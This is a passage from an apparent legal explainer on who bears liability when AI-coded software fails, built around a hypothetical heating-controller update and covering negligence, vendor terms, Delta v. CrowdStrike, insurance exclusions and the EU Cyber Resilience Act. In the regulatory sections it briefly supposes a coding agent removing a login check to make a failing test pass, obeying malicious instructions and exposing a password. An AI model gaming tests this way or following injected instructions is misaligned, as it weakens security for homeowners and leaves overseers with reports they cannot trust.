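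The probabilities are hard to estimate. The published studies count faulty lines and pull requests, but they don't measure how often a heating update will freeze a building. The software maker's own history would be more useful. If five of its last 1,000 comparable updates had caused heating failures, 0.5% would be a fair estimate. The court also has to use the loss that would have been expected before the release, because a court that starts from the actual damage will tend to overestimate the risk.

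Judges seldom do this arithmetic explicitly, and English judges weigh the same factors without a formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside the ground. Batsmen had hit a ball that far only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), however, the Privy Council held that a reasonable person does not ignore even a small risk of serious damage if it is easy to remove. The heating company therefore could not rely on *Bolton v Stone* if it skipped a ten-minute sensor test.

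### Whose carelessness counts

An employer is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if the employer itself was careful. If the engineer who approved the update in four minutes was careless, the software maker is liable for that approval. Four minutes may be enough to review a ten-line change, so the shops would have to show what the engineer failed to check.

Vicarious liability does not extend easily to a coding agent, because it depends on a wrong committed by a person. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that AI systems lack the consciousness and culpability on which legal accountability rests. American agency law treats a computer program, even one called an agent, as an instrument of whoever uses it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on English law and new technology,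 took a similar view in a draft statement on liability for AI harms, opened for consultation in January 2026. According to the draft, an AI system has no legal personality and cannot be liable, so ordinary principles such as negligence apply to the people and businesses behind it.

If a human programmer had written the sensor routine carelessly, the software maker would be liable even if its management, testing and review had been excellent. If an agent writes the same routine, no employee has written it carelessly, so the shops must show that the company was at fault in how it chose, instructed or checked the agent. Replacing programmers with agents could therefore reduce a company's liability in negligence without making its software any safer.

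Courts can narrow the gap by expecting more care from the business itself. A Canadian tribunal did something like this in a 2024 ruling against Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

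### Causation and California's ban on blaming the AI

California has ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, added by the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, reported no known case of a defendant winning with that defence, so the law mainly prevents defendants from winning with it in future.

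Business groups objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The enacted text expressly permits evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person or entity. If the heating case arose in California, the software maker could still argue that a broken boiler caused the damage, that nobody could have foreseen the fault, or that the agent vendor sold a product with a known flaw and should bear part of the loss. The agent could not bear a share, because it is neither a person nor an entity with money. The claimant must still prove every element of negligence.

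For one of those elements, the claimant normally has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the damage. A claim can fail on this element even after the court has found carelessness. Under the Hand formula, it is careless to skip a cheap review that catches a third of faults. But if that catch rate is the only evidence, the review would probably have missed this fault too, and the shops would lose. The review in the worked example would have caught 60% of failures, which is just enough to meet the standard.

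The shops should therefore focus on this particular fault rather than on general catch rates. Their expert could show that the error was visible in the changed lines, or that unplugging a sensor would have revealed it every time. The missing sensor test is a better basis for the claim than the hurried review, because the test would almost certainly have found the error.

In the second version of the case, the software maker would argue that the intruder, not the missing login, caused the damage. Courts are reluctant to hold a business responsible for a stranger's crime, but they make exceptions when the business created the opportunity and the crime was foreseeable. A login exists to keep strangers out, so an intrusion is the very risk the software maker should have guarded against.

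Damage is the easiest element for the shops to prove, because ruined stock is property damage. They can recover its full value. Homeowners and the two people who needed hospital treatment can also claim in negligence, but in the EU they have little reason to take on the extra burden of proof. In Britain they may have to, because the Consumer Protection Act might not cover a defect that arose after sale.

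## Dividing the loss between businesses by contract and insurance

The service firm in the heating case can recover its lost business only under a contract, probably with the software maker or whoever sold it the controller. When business software fails, the companies involved also usually argue mainly about the terms of their contracts.

A supplier's contract usually contains a promise of quality, called a warranty, and clauses that limit what the supplier owes if it breaks that promise. An exclusion clause removes liability for certain kinds of loss, such as lost profit, and a cap sets a maximum on liability for the rest. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss, usually from claims by outsiders.

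Suppose the service firm bought its controller from the software maker for 400 euros, on terms that exclude lost profit and cap liability at the price. The firm could recover at most 400 euros. If the terms instead excluded only "consequential" loss, it might recover ordinary lost profit, at least in England, where courts have traditionally applied that word only to losses arising from unusual circumstances.

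A software maker that has to pay its customers will try to recover the money from the agent vendor, but the vendor's contract also limits liability.

### What agent vendors promise

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, as of February 2026. The providers generally let users own the output but make them responsible for checking it. OpenAI tells users in its terms to evaluate output for accuracy, "including using human review as appropriate". That term would not help a software maker whose engineer approved an update in four minutes.

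Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users accept the risk of using its services. This covers "actions" such as manipulating software, so it applies to commands an agent runs as well as to code it writes. The terms cap Anthropic's total liability at the amount the user paid or 100 dollars, whichever is greater. A freelancer who had paid 240 dollars and lost a database worth 50,000 dollars could recover at most 240 dollars.

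Under some terms, the user may have to compensate the vendor. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, requires users to indemnify it against claims relating to their inputs and outputs. If a homeowner sued JetBrains over code its assistant had written, JetBrains could try to recover the cost from its customer. Cursor's narrower indemnity covers unauthorised use, breaches of law or of other people's rights, and content the user submitted, so an ordinary bug might not trigger it.

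Treude finds this allocation coherent when a person closely supervises an assistant, but less clearly adequate when an agent makes many changes by itself. Vendors can reasonably defend it because they charge the same subscription whether the customer is building a recipe app or a heating controller, and only the customer knows which. But only the vendor can correct an error the agent keeps making, and a liability cap of a few hundred dollars gives it little financial reason to do so.

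#### Copyright claims and faulty code

Business customers get better terms, mostly on copyright. OpenAI indemnifies enterprise customers against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless they disabled or ignored relevant filtering or safety features. Its beta services carry no indemnity. Anthropic's commercial terms of 2025 contained a similar promise and otherwise capped liability at the fees paid over twelve months. Neither indemnity would pay for the homeowners' burst pipes, because their claims are for property damage, not infringement.

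Conventional software contracts make the same distinction. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike tells investors that its customer contracts generally include indemnities for intellectual property claims, and that it has only occasionally agreed to other indemnities. A vendor can estimate its copyright risk from its own training data and filters, but the cost of a bug depends on what the customer's software controls.

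A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for more protection. TechTarget's *What the Delta-CrowdStrike lawsuit may mean for IT contracts* describes indemnities that make a vendor responsible for lawsuits against its customer after an outage the vendor caused. The software maker could ask for the same protection against claims over faulty agent-written code, but the cap on the vendor's liability would probably stay low because, as the article points out, a vendor is unlikely to accept $20 million of potential liability for a $100,000 contract.

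### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The best-known current dispute over such a cap began on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software disabled more than eight million Windows devices. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimates its out-of-pocket losses at more than 500 million dollars. CrowdStrike argues that its contract with Delta limits its liability to "single-digit millions", which could reduce the claim at least fiftyfold. Nobody has blamed a coding agent, but an agent-written update could cause the same dispute.

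In its complaint, Delta (2024) alleged that the installed software defined 20 data fields and the update added a 21st, which made the program read memory it had no permission to read and crashed Windows. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have seen the crash if it had tested the update on one computer. It also alleged that CrowdStrike sent the update to everyone at once, had no way to reverse it, and installed it on Delta's machines although Delta had not enabled automatic updates. In its later analysis, CrowdStrike accepted that such updates should go out in stages.

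Delta's lawyers argued in a letter quoted by TechTarget that the contract does not cap liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Under Georgia law, gross negligence means failing to take even the slight care that an inattentive person of common sense would take. CrowdStrike denies this and filed its own federal lawsuit on the same day as Delta's, asking the court to declare that its liability was limited, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *CrowdStrike strikes back against Delta with a lawsuit of its own* (2024). It also blames Delta's outdated systems for the slow recovery. American and United were almost back to normal within three days, so that argument could reduce the damages even if the cap fails.

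In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta's claims against CrowdStrike for gross negligence and computer trespass to proceed. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that she noted the public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company did something "horribly wrong". She dismissed the part of the fraud claim that concerned statements made before the June 2022 contract. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim.

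Ellerbe did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or what the cap covers. A Georgia judge can dismiss a claim at this stage only if it is certain to fail. Press accounts of who won differ. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) emphasised that most of the lawsuit could continue. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* went too far in inferring that the cap would probably hold. It based this on Ellerbe's rejection of Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule and her statement that two "sophisticated business entities" could have contracted out of it. CrowdStrike's report for the quarter ending in April 2026 stated that discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, was still under way.

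A federal court in Texas dismissed claims by passengers who sued CrowdStrike directly, as CrowdStrike (2025) announced. The court ruled that the Airline Deregulation Act, which bars state-law claims related to airline services, protected CrowdStrike as well as the airlines. An appeal court upheld the decision in May 2026. The heating customers would not face that obstacle.

The heating update looks less extreme than the Falcon update as Delta describes it. The agent ran some tests and an engineer looked at the change, which a court might regard as slight care. If so, a liability cap in the software maker's contract with the service firm would still be enforceable under the Georgia standard, even though a careful company would have tested the update with a sensor unplugged.

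### Where the law overrides a cap

Other legal systems are less willing to enforce caps, especially in standard terms that the customer could not negotiate. In Germany, a supplier's standard terms cannot exclude liability for gross negligence or for injury, and courts largely apply this to contracts between businesses too. A supplier that breaches an essential duty, even through ordinary carelessness, normally remains liable for the typical, foreseeable loss, so a cap of 60,000 euros on a 3.3 million euro loss would be hard to defend.

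English law has no special rule for gross negligence. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence, and any limit in its standard terms on liability for other losses must be reasonable. In *St Albans v ICL*, the dispute over the faulty tax program, the courts refused to enforce a £100,000 cap, partly because ICL had £50 million of insurance. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal enforced a cap between two experienced businesses that had negotiated their contract.

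A software maker in Germany may lose the German protection against liability caps by accepting terms governed by Californian law. California's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, but that would rarely help after a coding error, which is almost never deliberate.

Consumers have stronger protection than businesses. Under the EU's directive on unfair terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. A retired teacher whose coding agent erased her laptop could therefore challenge the 100-dollar cap. She may also have a claim under the Product Liability Directive, which no contract can limit.

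### Recourse between firms that are both liable

Suppose the software maker has paid the homeowners 2.4 million euros and a court finds that the agent vendor is also liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. Article 14 of the Directive lets the software maker claim a contribution from the vendor, but national law determines the amount. Under German law, each party's share has traditionally depended mainly on how far it caused the damage. A vendor with a 30% share would owe the software maker 720,000 euros.

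Under Article 12, a manufacturer that builds a software component into its product can agree by contract to give up such a recourse claim against the supplier, if the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or a balance sheet total of no more than 10 million euros. European Union rules also count its partner and linked companies, so a six-person subsidiary of a large software group would not qualify. An independent six-person firm that sells a sensor library would, and the waiver would still cover that component if the firm later grew.

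The waiver does not stop the homeowners from suing the small firm, which could have to pay them the full 2.4 million and pursue the software maker for its share. To be safe, the small firm also needs the software maker's promise to cover such claims.

Article 12 expressly permits small suppliers to agree on a waiver of recourse, but the large agent vendors are too big for this exception. The better reading is that they can still cap recourse by contract unless national contract law invalidates the cap, because Article 15 forbids limits only "in relation to the injured person" and Article 14 refers recourse to national law. A software maker might argue instead that, because Article 12 mentions only small suppliers, large ones may not limit recourse at all.

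### Which insurance policy pays

| Policy | What it typically covers | Use in the heating case |
|---|---|---|
| General and product liability | Injury and physical damage to other people's property | Pipes, shop stock, hospital treatment |
| Technology errors and omissions (E&O) | Customers' financial losses from faulty software or services | The service firm's lost trade |
| Cyber | Costs of attacks and, in some policies, of system failures | The software maker's own costs after the intrusion |

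These policies leave gaps between them. E&O policies often exclude injury and property damage, and many general liability policies exclude damage from cyberattacks. In the second version of the heating case, where an intruder turns the heating off, the software maker's cyber policy could exclude the burst pipes because they are physical damage, and its liability policy could exclude them because an attack caused them.

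A customer may recover its losses faster from its own insurer than by suing the supplier. Southwest Airlines claimed under its cyber insurance after a computer failure, and the law firm Crowell & Moring reports that in January 2026 a Texas federal court read the cover broadly, including the costs of rerouting passengers. CrowdStrike, a supplier, has made settlement offers to some customers, in amounts it calls immaterial, and expects its own insurance to cover them entirely.

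#### The AI exclusions of 2026

In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Agent Liability and Insurance* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog article that relies on law firms and trade publications, describes three forms. CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) linked to generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, so the heating claims would remain covered. CG 35 08 applies to products already sold and work already finished, so it is the form most relevant to a device maker.

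According to Vaughan, several large insurers, including Chubb and Travelers, had filed to use such forms by April 2026, and state regulators had approved more than 80% of the filings. An approved form applies only if the insurer attaches it to a policy, so these figures don't show how many software makers have lost cover.

It is unclear how the exclusions apply to agent-written code. The heating controller contains no AI, but an insurer would argue that the damage is linked to generative AI because an AI wrote the sensor routine. The software maker would reply that ordinary code failed and that the exclusion is meant for products that generate content. American courts usually interpret ambiguous exclusions against the insurer, but they tend to read causal phrases such as "arising out of" broadly. A software maker would do better to have the insurer confirm in writing that the policy covers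 agent-written code.

Specialist insurers are selling replacement cover. Testudo, backed by Lloyd's of London's start-up programme, offers up to $9.25 million per customer. The risks Vaughan lists include copyright claims and injury from relying on AI guidance, but do not obviously include pipes bursting because of a coding error.

#### What applicants have to document

Insurers commonly ask companies applying for E&O cover about their standard contracts, testing and past claims, and ask those applying for cyber cover about backups and login security. Vaughan advises businesses to keep session logs, the model version and the instructions in force. He expects insurers to ask for these records, though he cites no application form that includes such a request.

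A business can lose its cover if it gives its insurer wrong answers. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel it. If a software maker tells its insurer that an engineer examines every change, the insurer is likely to question a change that was approved in four minutes.

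### Following the money in the heating case

This example assumes that the homeowners and shops win their full 3.3 million euros from the software maker, and it leaves out the injuries, the service firm and legal costs. The software maker has product liability insurance with a limit of 2.5 million euros. It pays the agent vendor 60,000 euros a year under a negotiated contract that makes the vendor responsible for faulty code, but only up to one year's fees.

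| Who bears the loss, in euros | Insurance pays, cap holds | AI exclusion applies, cap holds | Insurance pays, cap fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 2,500,000 | 0 | 2,310,000 |
| Agent vendor | 60,000 | 60,000 | 990,000 |
| Software maker | 740,000 | 3,240,000 | 0 |

The last column shows the result if a court holds the vendor responsible for 30% of the loss. The software maker first uses the vendor's payment to cover the 800,000 euros its insurance did not pay, and the insurer takes the remaining 190,000. German law gives the policyholder this priority, but some other countries divide recoveries differently.

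The deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays itself, could determine whether the insurer pays for the pipes. If it is 10,000 euros per claim and each home counts as a separate claim, the insurer pays nothing, because each home lost only 8,000 euros. If the policy treats all losses from one faulty update as a single event, the software maker pays only the first 10,000 euros of the total.

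In the middle column, a small software maker would probably become insolvent. The homeowners' own insurers would then bear much of the cost of the pipes, and the shops would have to rely on their own cover. The 60,000-euro cap binds only the software maker, so the homeowners could still pursue the agent vendor for the full 2.4 million if a court accepted that the vendor had manufactured a defective component. An indemnity like JetBrains' would entitle the vendor to recover that money from the software maker, which could pay little of it if it were insolvent.

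## Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act and answering regulators

The software maker's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act begin while it is still designing the controller, and it cannot transfer them to an agent vendor by contract. The Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), applies directly in every European Union member state, without the national legislation that the Product Liability Directive requires. Manufacturers have had to report attacks on their products since 11 September 2026. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027, a few weeks before the controllers in the heating case go on sale.

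The European Commission adopted guidance on the Act, C(2026) 5252, on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret EU law authoritatively. But in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), Jones Day expects market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, to rely on it to interpret the Act consistently.

### Which products and faults the Act covers

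The Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, if a business supplies it on the EU market. A connected heating controller qualifies, and its phone app is probably part of the same product. The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) treats a fitness wearable and the app that displays its readings as a single product, even though customers download the app separately. The Act also covers the server functions that let owners adjust their heating by phone, which count as "remote data processing". Addleshaw Goddard explains that a web application people use only through a browser is outside the Act unless it supports a product's functions. A booking system like PocketOS's would be outside it on that basis.

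The pipeline that builds and sends out the updates is not part of the product either. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the final guidance excludes such pipelines, along with systems for distributing security updates, from remote data processing. This is because the definition covers only processing that the product needs to perform one of its functions. An installed controller, for example, keeps heating the house when the pipeline is down. Under Recital 11, the rules on remote processing also do not extend to the security of a manufacturer's networks as a whole.

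The software maker still has to consider its pipeline, because Article 13 requires it to take cybersecurity risks into account during development, production and delivery. Annex I also requires it to distribute updates securely. If an attacker used the coding agent's credentials to plant malicious code in an update, the maker would have to report this as a severe incident, even though the break-in happened outside the product.

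The sensor fault is mostly outside the Act because it can freeze a building without an attacker. It would count as a vulnerability if somebody could trigger it deliberately, for example by jamming a wireless sensor. Otherwise, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation applies to controllers sold to consumers. Its separate duty to report accidents that injure people would cover the two hospital cases.

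Products that reached the market before 11 December 2027 are subject only to the reporting duties, unless someone substantially modifies them later. Each unit of hardware counts separately, so a controller sold in January 2028 must meet the full requirements even if its design dates from 2024. That doesn't necessarily mean redesigning it. SKW Schwarz's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that a manufacturer that can no longer show how it dealt with risks during the original development may carry out a current risk assessment instead. This would help a company whose agents wrote much of its code in 2026 if nobody kept the session logs.

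### Risk assessment and essential requirements

The maker first has to identify its product's cybersecurity risks, decide how to deal with them and record the result. According to Orrick's summary of the guidance, neither the company's tolerance for risk nor cost determines how much security is enough. A negligence court, by contrast, would weigh the cost of a precaution against the expected loss. Under the Act, if the available measures cannot reduce a risk sufficiently, the maker may have to change the design or remove a function, such as remote control.

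A sensible assessment would also cover how the code is produced. Sun and colleagues found that agents write more insecure code when similar code in the project is insecure, so old, weak login code in the controllers is a risk for every new feature an agent adds.

Annex I then lists thirteen product requirements, which apply where the assessment shows they are relevant. They include secure default settings, protection of data and commands against manipulation, and few points of attack. The open remote interface most clearly breaches the requirement to protect the product from unauthorised access, for instance through authentication.

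Another requirement is to record relevant internal activity, such as access to the controller's functions. A homeowner would probably rely on this requirement to argue that the controller should have logged remote commands. But users must be able to opt out of the recording, and a homeowner who did so could hardly blame the maker for the missing entries.

### Whether agent-written code is a third-party component

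Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components. Recital 34 suggests checking whether the component has a CE marking (the manufacturer's sign that a product meets EU rules), whether it receives regular security updates and whether public databases list any vulnerabilities in it. The manufacturer may also need to run extra security tests.

If agent-written code counted as a component from the agent vendor, the software maker would have to make these checks. But a sensor routine that an agent generated this morning has no CE marking, update history or database entry to check, so only the tests would be useful.

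Code written by an agent is better read as the maker's own, which means the maker must design, develop and test it under the full requirements of Annex I. The Act's definition of a manufacturer includes a business that has someone else develop its product and then markets it under its own name, so the maker remains responsible for code it didn't write. The draft guidance supports this reading indirectly. Under the guidance, source code counts as software, which avoids the dispute over recital 13 of the Product Liability Directive, but unfinished code shared for testing or review does not count as being on the market. An agent's pull request is such code, so submitting one would not make the agent's vendor the manufacturer of a regulated component.

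The draft guidance has no entry on AI-written code in its table of contents, and the summaries of the final guidance by Orrick, Addleshaw Goddard and SKW Schwarz mention no passage on it. The Commission has said only that later guidance may explain how the Act interacts with the AI Act. Sonar's *Does the CRA apply to AI-generated code?* argues that the requirements are the same for AI-written code and that the manufacturer remains responsible. Sonar sells tools for checking code, but the Act's text supports its reading, since none of the requirements depends on who or what wrote the code.

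A library that the agent adds to the project is a third-party component, even if no engineer chose it. The software maker must check the library and report any vulnerability it later finds there to whoever maintains it. Addleshaw Goddard notes that this reporting duty ends once the maker no longer relies on the original maintainer for new versions or fixes. If an agent copies part of a library into the controller's code and rewrites it, the maker may therefore have nobody to report to, and nobody else will repair the copy.

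### The file that a regulator can demand

The maker must list the product's components in a machine-readable software bill of materials that covers at least the top-level dependencies, the components that the product uses directly. The added library belongs on the list, but the agent's own sensor routine does not. The copied and rewritten library code would usually be left off too, because it no longer arrives as a separate package. A tool that checks the list against known vulnerabilities would then miss any in that code.

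The bill of materials goes into the technical documentation. Under Annex VII, the documentation also contains a description of the product's architecture and development, the process for handling vulnerabilities, the risk assessment, test reports and the reasons for the length of support. Annex VII does not mention session logs or require manufacturers to state whether an AI wrote the code.

A regulator may still be able to obtain a session log. Article 53 gives market surveillance authorities access, on a reasoned request, to the data they need to assess a product's design, development and vulnerability handling, including related internal documents. If an authority wants to know how the controller lost its login check, the changed code shows that the check was removed, and the log may show whether the agent removed it to make a failing test pass and whether anyone saw it do so. The manufacturer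 could object that the authority needs only the product and its test results to judge conformity. That objection is weaker here than in a civil court, because Article 53 covers the manufacturer's processes as well as its product.

The maker must keep the documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market or for the support period, whichever is longer. This period runs separately for each controller, so selling one in June 2030 extends the duty to at least June 2040. By then the maker may have replaced its coding agent several times, so it shouldn't rely on a vendor's website to store its evidence.

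#### Checking conformity before sale

Before selling the controllers, the software maker must assess whether they meet the requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE marking. Most manufacturers can do the assessment themselves. The Act has stricter procedures for "important" products, such as smart door locks and alarm systems, and for "critical" ones. Orrick explains that a product's category depends only on its core functionality. A heating controller that can also sound an alarm when a window opens would probably still be an ordinary product.

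A product that follows a harmonised standard can be presumed to conform to the Act, but only after the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, reported that the EU had not cited any by late July. Until it does, manufacturers have to justify their security measures requirement by requirement.

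### When an agent's update is a substantial modification

A substantially modified product counts as new, so its manufacturer must assess its conformity again. Under Article 3, a change is substantial if it affects compliance with the product requirements in Annex I or alters the intended purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. It doesn't matter who wrote the update or how long it is. SKW Schwarz describes an example from the guidance in which an update lets a system control machines when it previously only displayed their data. This modification is substantial because it changes the system's purpose.

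Most security fixes are not substantial modifications. However, Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission amended the guidance to count a security update as one if it brings new or increased risks that the original assessment did not foresee. An update could do this by adding an interface that outsiders can reach. An engineer may ask an agent to fix a connection problem and get a working fix plus a new remote diagnostic port. The maker has to notice the port to know that the product needs a new assessment.

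This applies less clearly to the open remote interface in the heating case. The update made the controller breach Annex I, which literally fits the definition of a substantial modification. The software maker could reply that it introduced the vulnerability by accident, and that if every such mistake counted, countless bugs would create new products. That argument has some merit, but it would not help much with the regulator, because selling or maintaining a controller without access protection breaches the Act whether or not the update was a substantial modification.

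The classification could matter more in a civil claim about an older device. The Product Liability Directive adopts the thresholds that product safety law sets for substantial modifications. If a court accepted the Act's threshold for this purpose, a 2028 update could bring a 2025 controller under the new Directive.

The Commission has clarified that a manufacturer that substantially modifies a controller sold before the Act fully applies must bring only the modified part into compliance, not the whole product. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed this clarification.

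### Testing and repair during the support period

The software maker must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. Five years is the minimum unless the expected use is shorter. If homeowners typically keep a heating controller for twelve years, the maker should plan to support it for twelve. A substantial modification requires the maker to reconsider the support period but does not automatically restart it.

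During that time the maker must fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide free security updates. It may limit fixes to the latest version if users can move to that version at no extra cost. SKW Schwarz points out that the maker can't do this if users would have to buy new hardware.

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, a roboticist, argued in 2026 that a one-time security assessment loses its value when AI can find flaws quickly. He founded Alias Robotics, which sells security products, so he has a commercial interest in more frequent testing. But his argument is a fair objection to relying on the conformity assessment alone. For example, a controller could pass the assessment in January 2028, and an AI tool released in March could find a way into it within an hour.

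The Act also requires the maker to test the product's security regularly and update its risk assessment when new information requires it. According to Orrick, repeating the same tests at intervals isn't enough under the guidance, because the maker must review whether new threats call for different ones. The Act forbids placing products on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Since each controller is placed on the market separately, a flaw found in March should prevent the maker from selling more unrepaired units in April.

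The Act sets no testing interval, which is a weakness. Under the guidance, testing frequency should be proportionate to the product's risk, so a software maker could claim that one test a year is enough for a thermostat. That claim will be hard to defend if attackers can scan every new release on the day it appears and the maker could run the same scan for a few euros.

### Reporting an attack

Manufacturers must report any actively exploited vulnerability, meaning one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. They must also report any severe incident affecting the product's security, such as the planting of malicious code in an update. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers file these reports through a single online platform, addressed to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) in the country of their main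 establishment. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, normally receives them at the same time.

SKW Schwarz explains that the manufacturer must assess an unconfirmed report without undue delay, and that the reporting period starts once this initial assessment makes it sufficiently certain that an attack has occurred. In the second version of the heating case, the reporting might proceed as follows.

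| Time in December 2028 | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 9th, 08:00 | Owners complain that their heating is off | The maker must investigate |
| Saturday 9th, 20:00 | Server records confirm a stranger's commands | The 24-hour and 72-hour periods start |
| Sunday 10th, 20:00 | | Early warning due |
| Tuesday 12th, 20:00 | | Fuller notification due |
| Thursday 14th | A corrected update is available | The 14-day period starts |
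| Thursday 28th | | Final report due |

For a severe incident, the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification. It must describe the likely root cause, so the maker might have to disclose that its agent had exposed a password or accepted malicious instructions. The maker must also tell affected users about the attack and, where necessary, how they can protect themselves. For example, a homeowner who learns that strangers can control her heating can disconnect the controller from the internet.

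Exactly when the maker became aware will often be disputed. cyberresilienceact.eu found that the platform did not record this time for exploited vulnerabilities when it opened in September 2026, so the maker needs its own records to prove it. If an automated monitor flags strange commands on Friday night and nobody reads the alert until Monday, the maker can argue that it did not become aware until then. But the guidance expects an assessment without undue delay, so the maker would have to explain why it did not begin one over the weekend.

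Addleshaw Goddard adds that the reporting duty continues after support has ended. A manufacturer must report a flaw in a third-party library only if someone has exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. If the manufacturer's agent finds a vulnerability during a routine test, with no sign of an attack, the manufacturer must therefore fix it but doesn't have to report it.

### Fines and civil claims

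According to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*, authorities can impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the essential requirements. The maximum is therefore 15 million euros unless a business's turnover exceeds 600 million. The same limits apply to breaches of the manufacturer's main duties, including reporting. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. Under Article 71, the provisions on fines apply only from December 2027, so the Act itself imposes no fine for missing a report before then.

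Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can lead to a fine of up to 5 million euros or 1% of turnover. A software maker would risk this fine if it had an agent write missing test reports after the authority asked for them, then presented them as originals. Authorities can also order a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall its product. Complying could cost more than a fine if a technician has to visit 30,000 homes.

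None of this money goes to the homeowners. The breach could still trigger the presumption of defect under the Product Liability Directive, unless the software maker persuades the court that access controls are meant to protect data rather than water pipes.

The maker's own technical documentation could defeat that argument. If the risk assessment lists "intruder turns off heating in winter" as a danger, the maker itself understood access control as protection against frozen buildings. Omitting such an obvious danger may breach Article 13. A homeowner has no right under the Act to see the file, but she can ask the court to order the maker to disclose it. The maker's reports to the authorities may also contain useful facts, although under Article 17 the mere act of notifying does not increase the maker's liability.

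The shops and the service firm cannot use the Directive. In Germany they could try section 823(2) of the Civil Code, which makes a business liable if it culpably breaches a law intended to protect the claimant. Unlike an ordinary negligence claim, this can cover pure economic loss, so even the service firm might recover its lost trade.

No court has decided whether the Act is a protective law of this kind. Recital 10 mentions the cybersecurity of products "for consumers and businesses alike", which favours the claimants. The maker would point out that the Act leaves enforcement to public authorities and, unlike the EU's data protection law, gives no right to damages. The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in a diesel emissions case, *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), holding that the EU's vehicle approval rules also protected individual buyers, partly because each car came with a certificate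 of conformity. A controller comes with a declaration of conformity. But the buyers in the diesel cases were claiming for the car itself, so it's uncertain whether the same reasoning would cover a shop's spoiled stock.

Consumer associations can bring representative actions over breaches of the Act that harm consumers' collective interests. One association could therefore act for all 300 households, most of which would be unlikely to hire a software expert for a dispute over 8,000 euros.

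### The AI Act and requests to AI companies

The EU's AI Act has separate logging rules for high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically while they operate, and both the provider and the business using the system must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. A 2026 amending law, the digital omnibus on AI, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as AI for selecting job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts.

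An ordinary coding agent is in neither group. The list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of heating, which could cover an AI that controls pressure in a district heating network. A coding agent that only writes the network's software is not such a component, because it isn't running when the network operates. It could become one if the operator let it issue commands to the live network. The home controller contains no AI, so the AI Act does not require its maker to keep the session log.

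The AI Act requires companies that make the language models behind coding agents to keep technical documentation on each general-purpose model, including its training and testing. Article 91 lets the Commission, through its AI Office, demand this documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The documentation describes the model in general, so it would rarely explain why an agent deleted a particular login check, but it could show that the vendor knew the model tended to remove safety checks.

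In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to hand over documents when it investigates possible violations of consumer protection law. It could use this power to obtain an agent vendor's records of earlier incidents. Those records could be important evidence for a homeowner who claims that a coding agent itself was defective. She would normally have to get them from the vendor through discovery, because the Commission generally keeps subpoenaed material confidential during an investigation.

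## Choosing what records of the agent's work to keep

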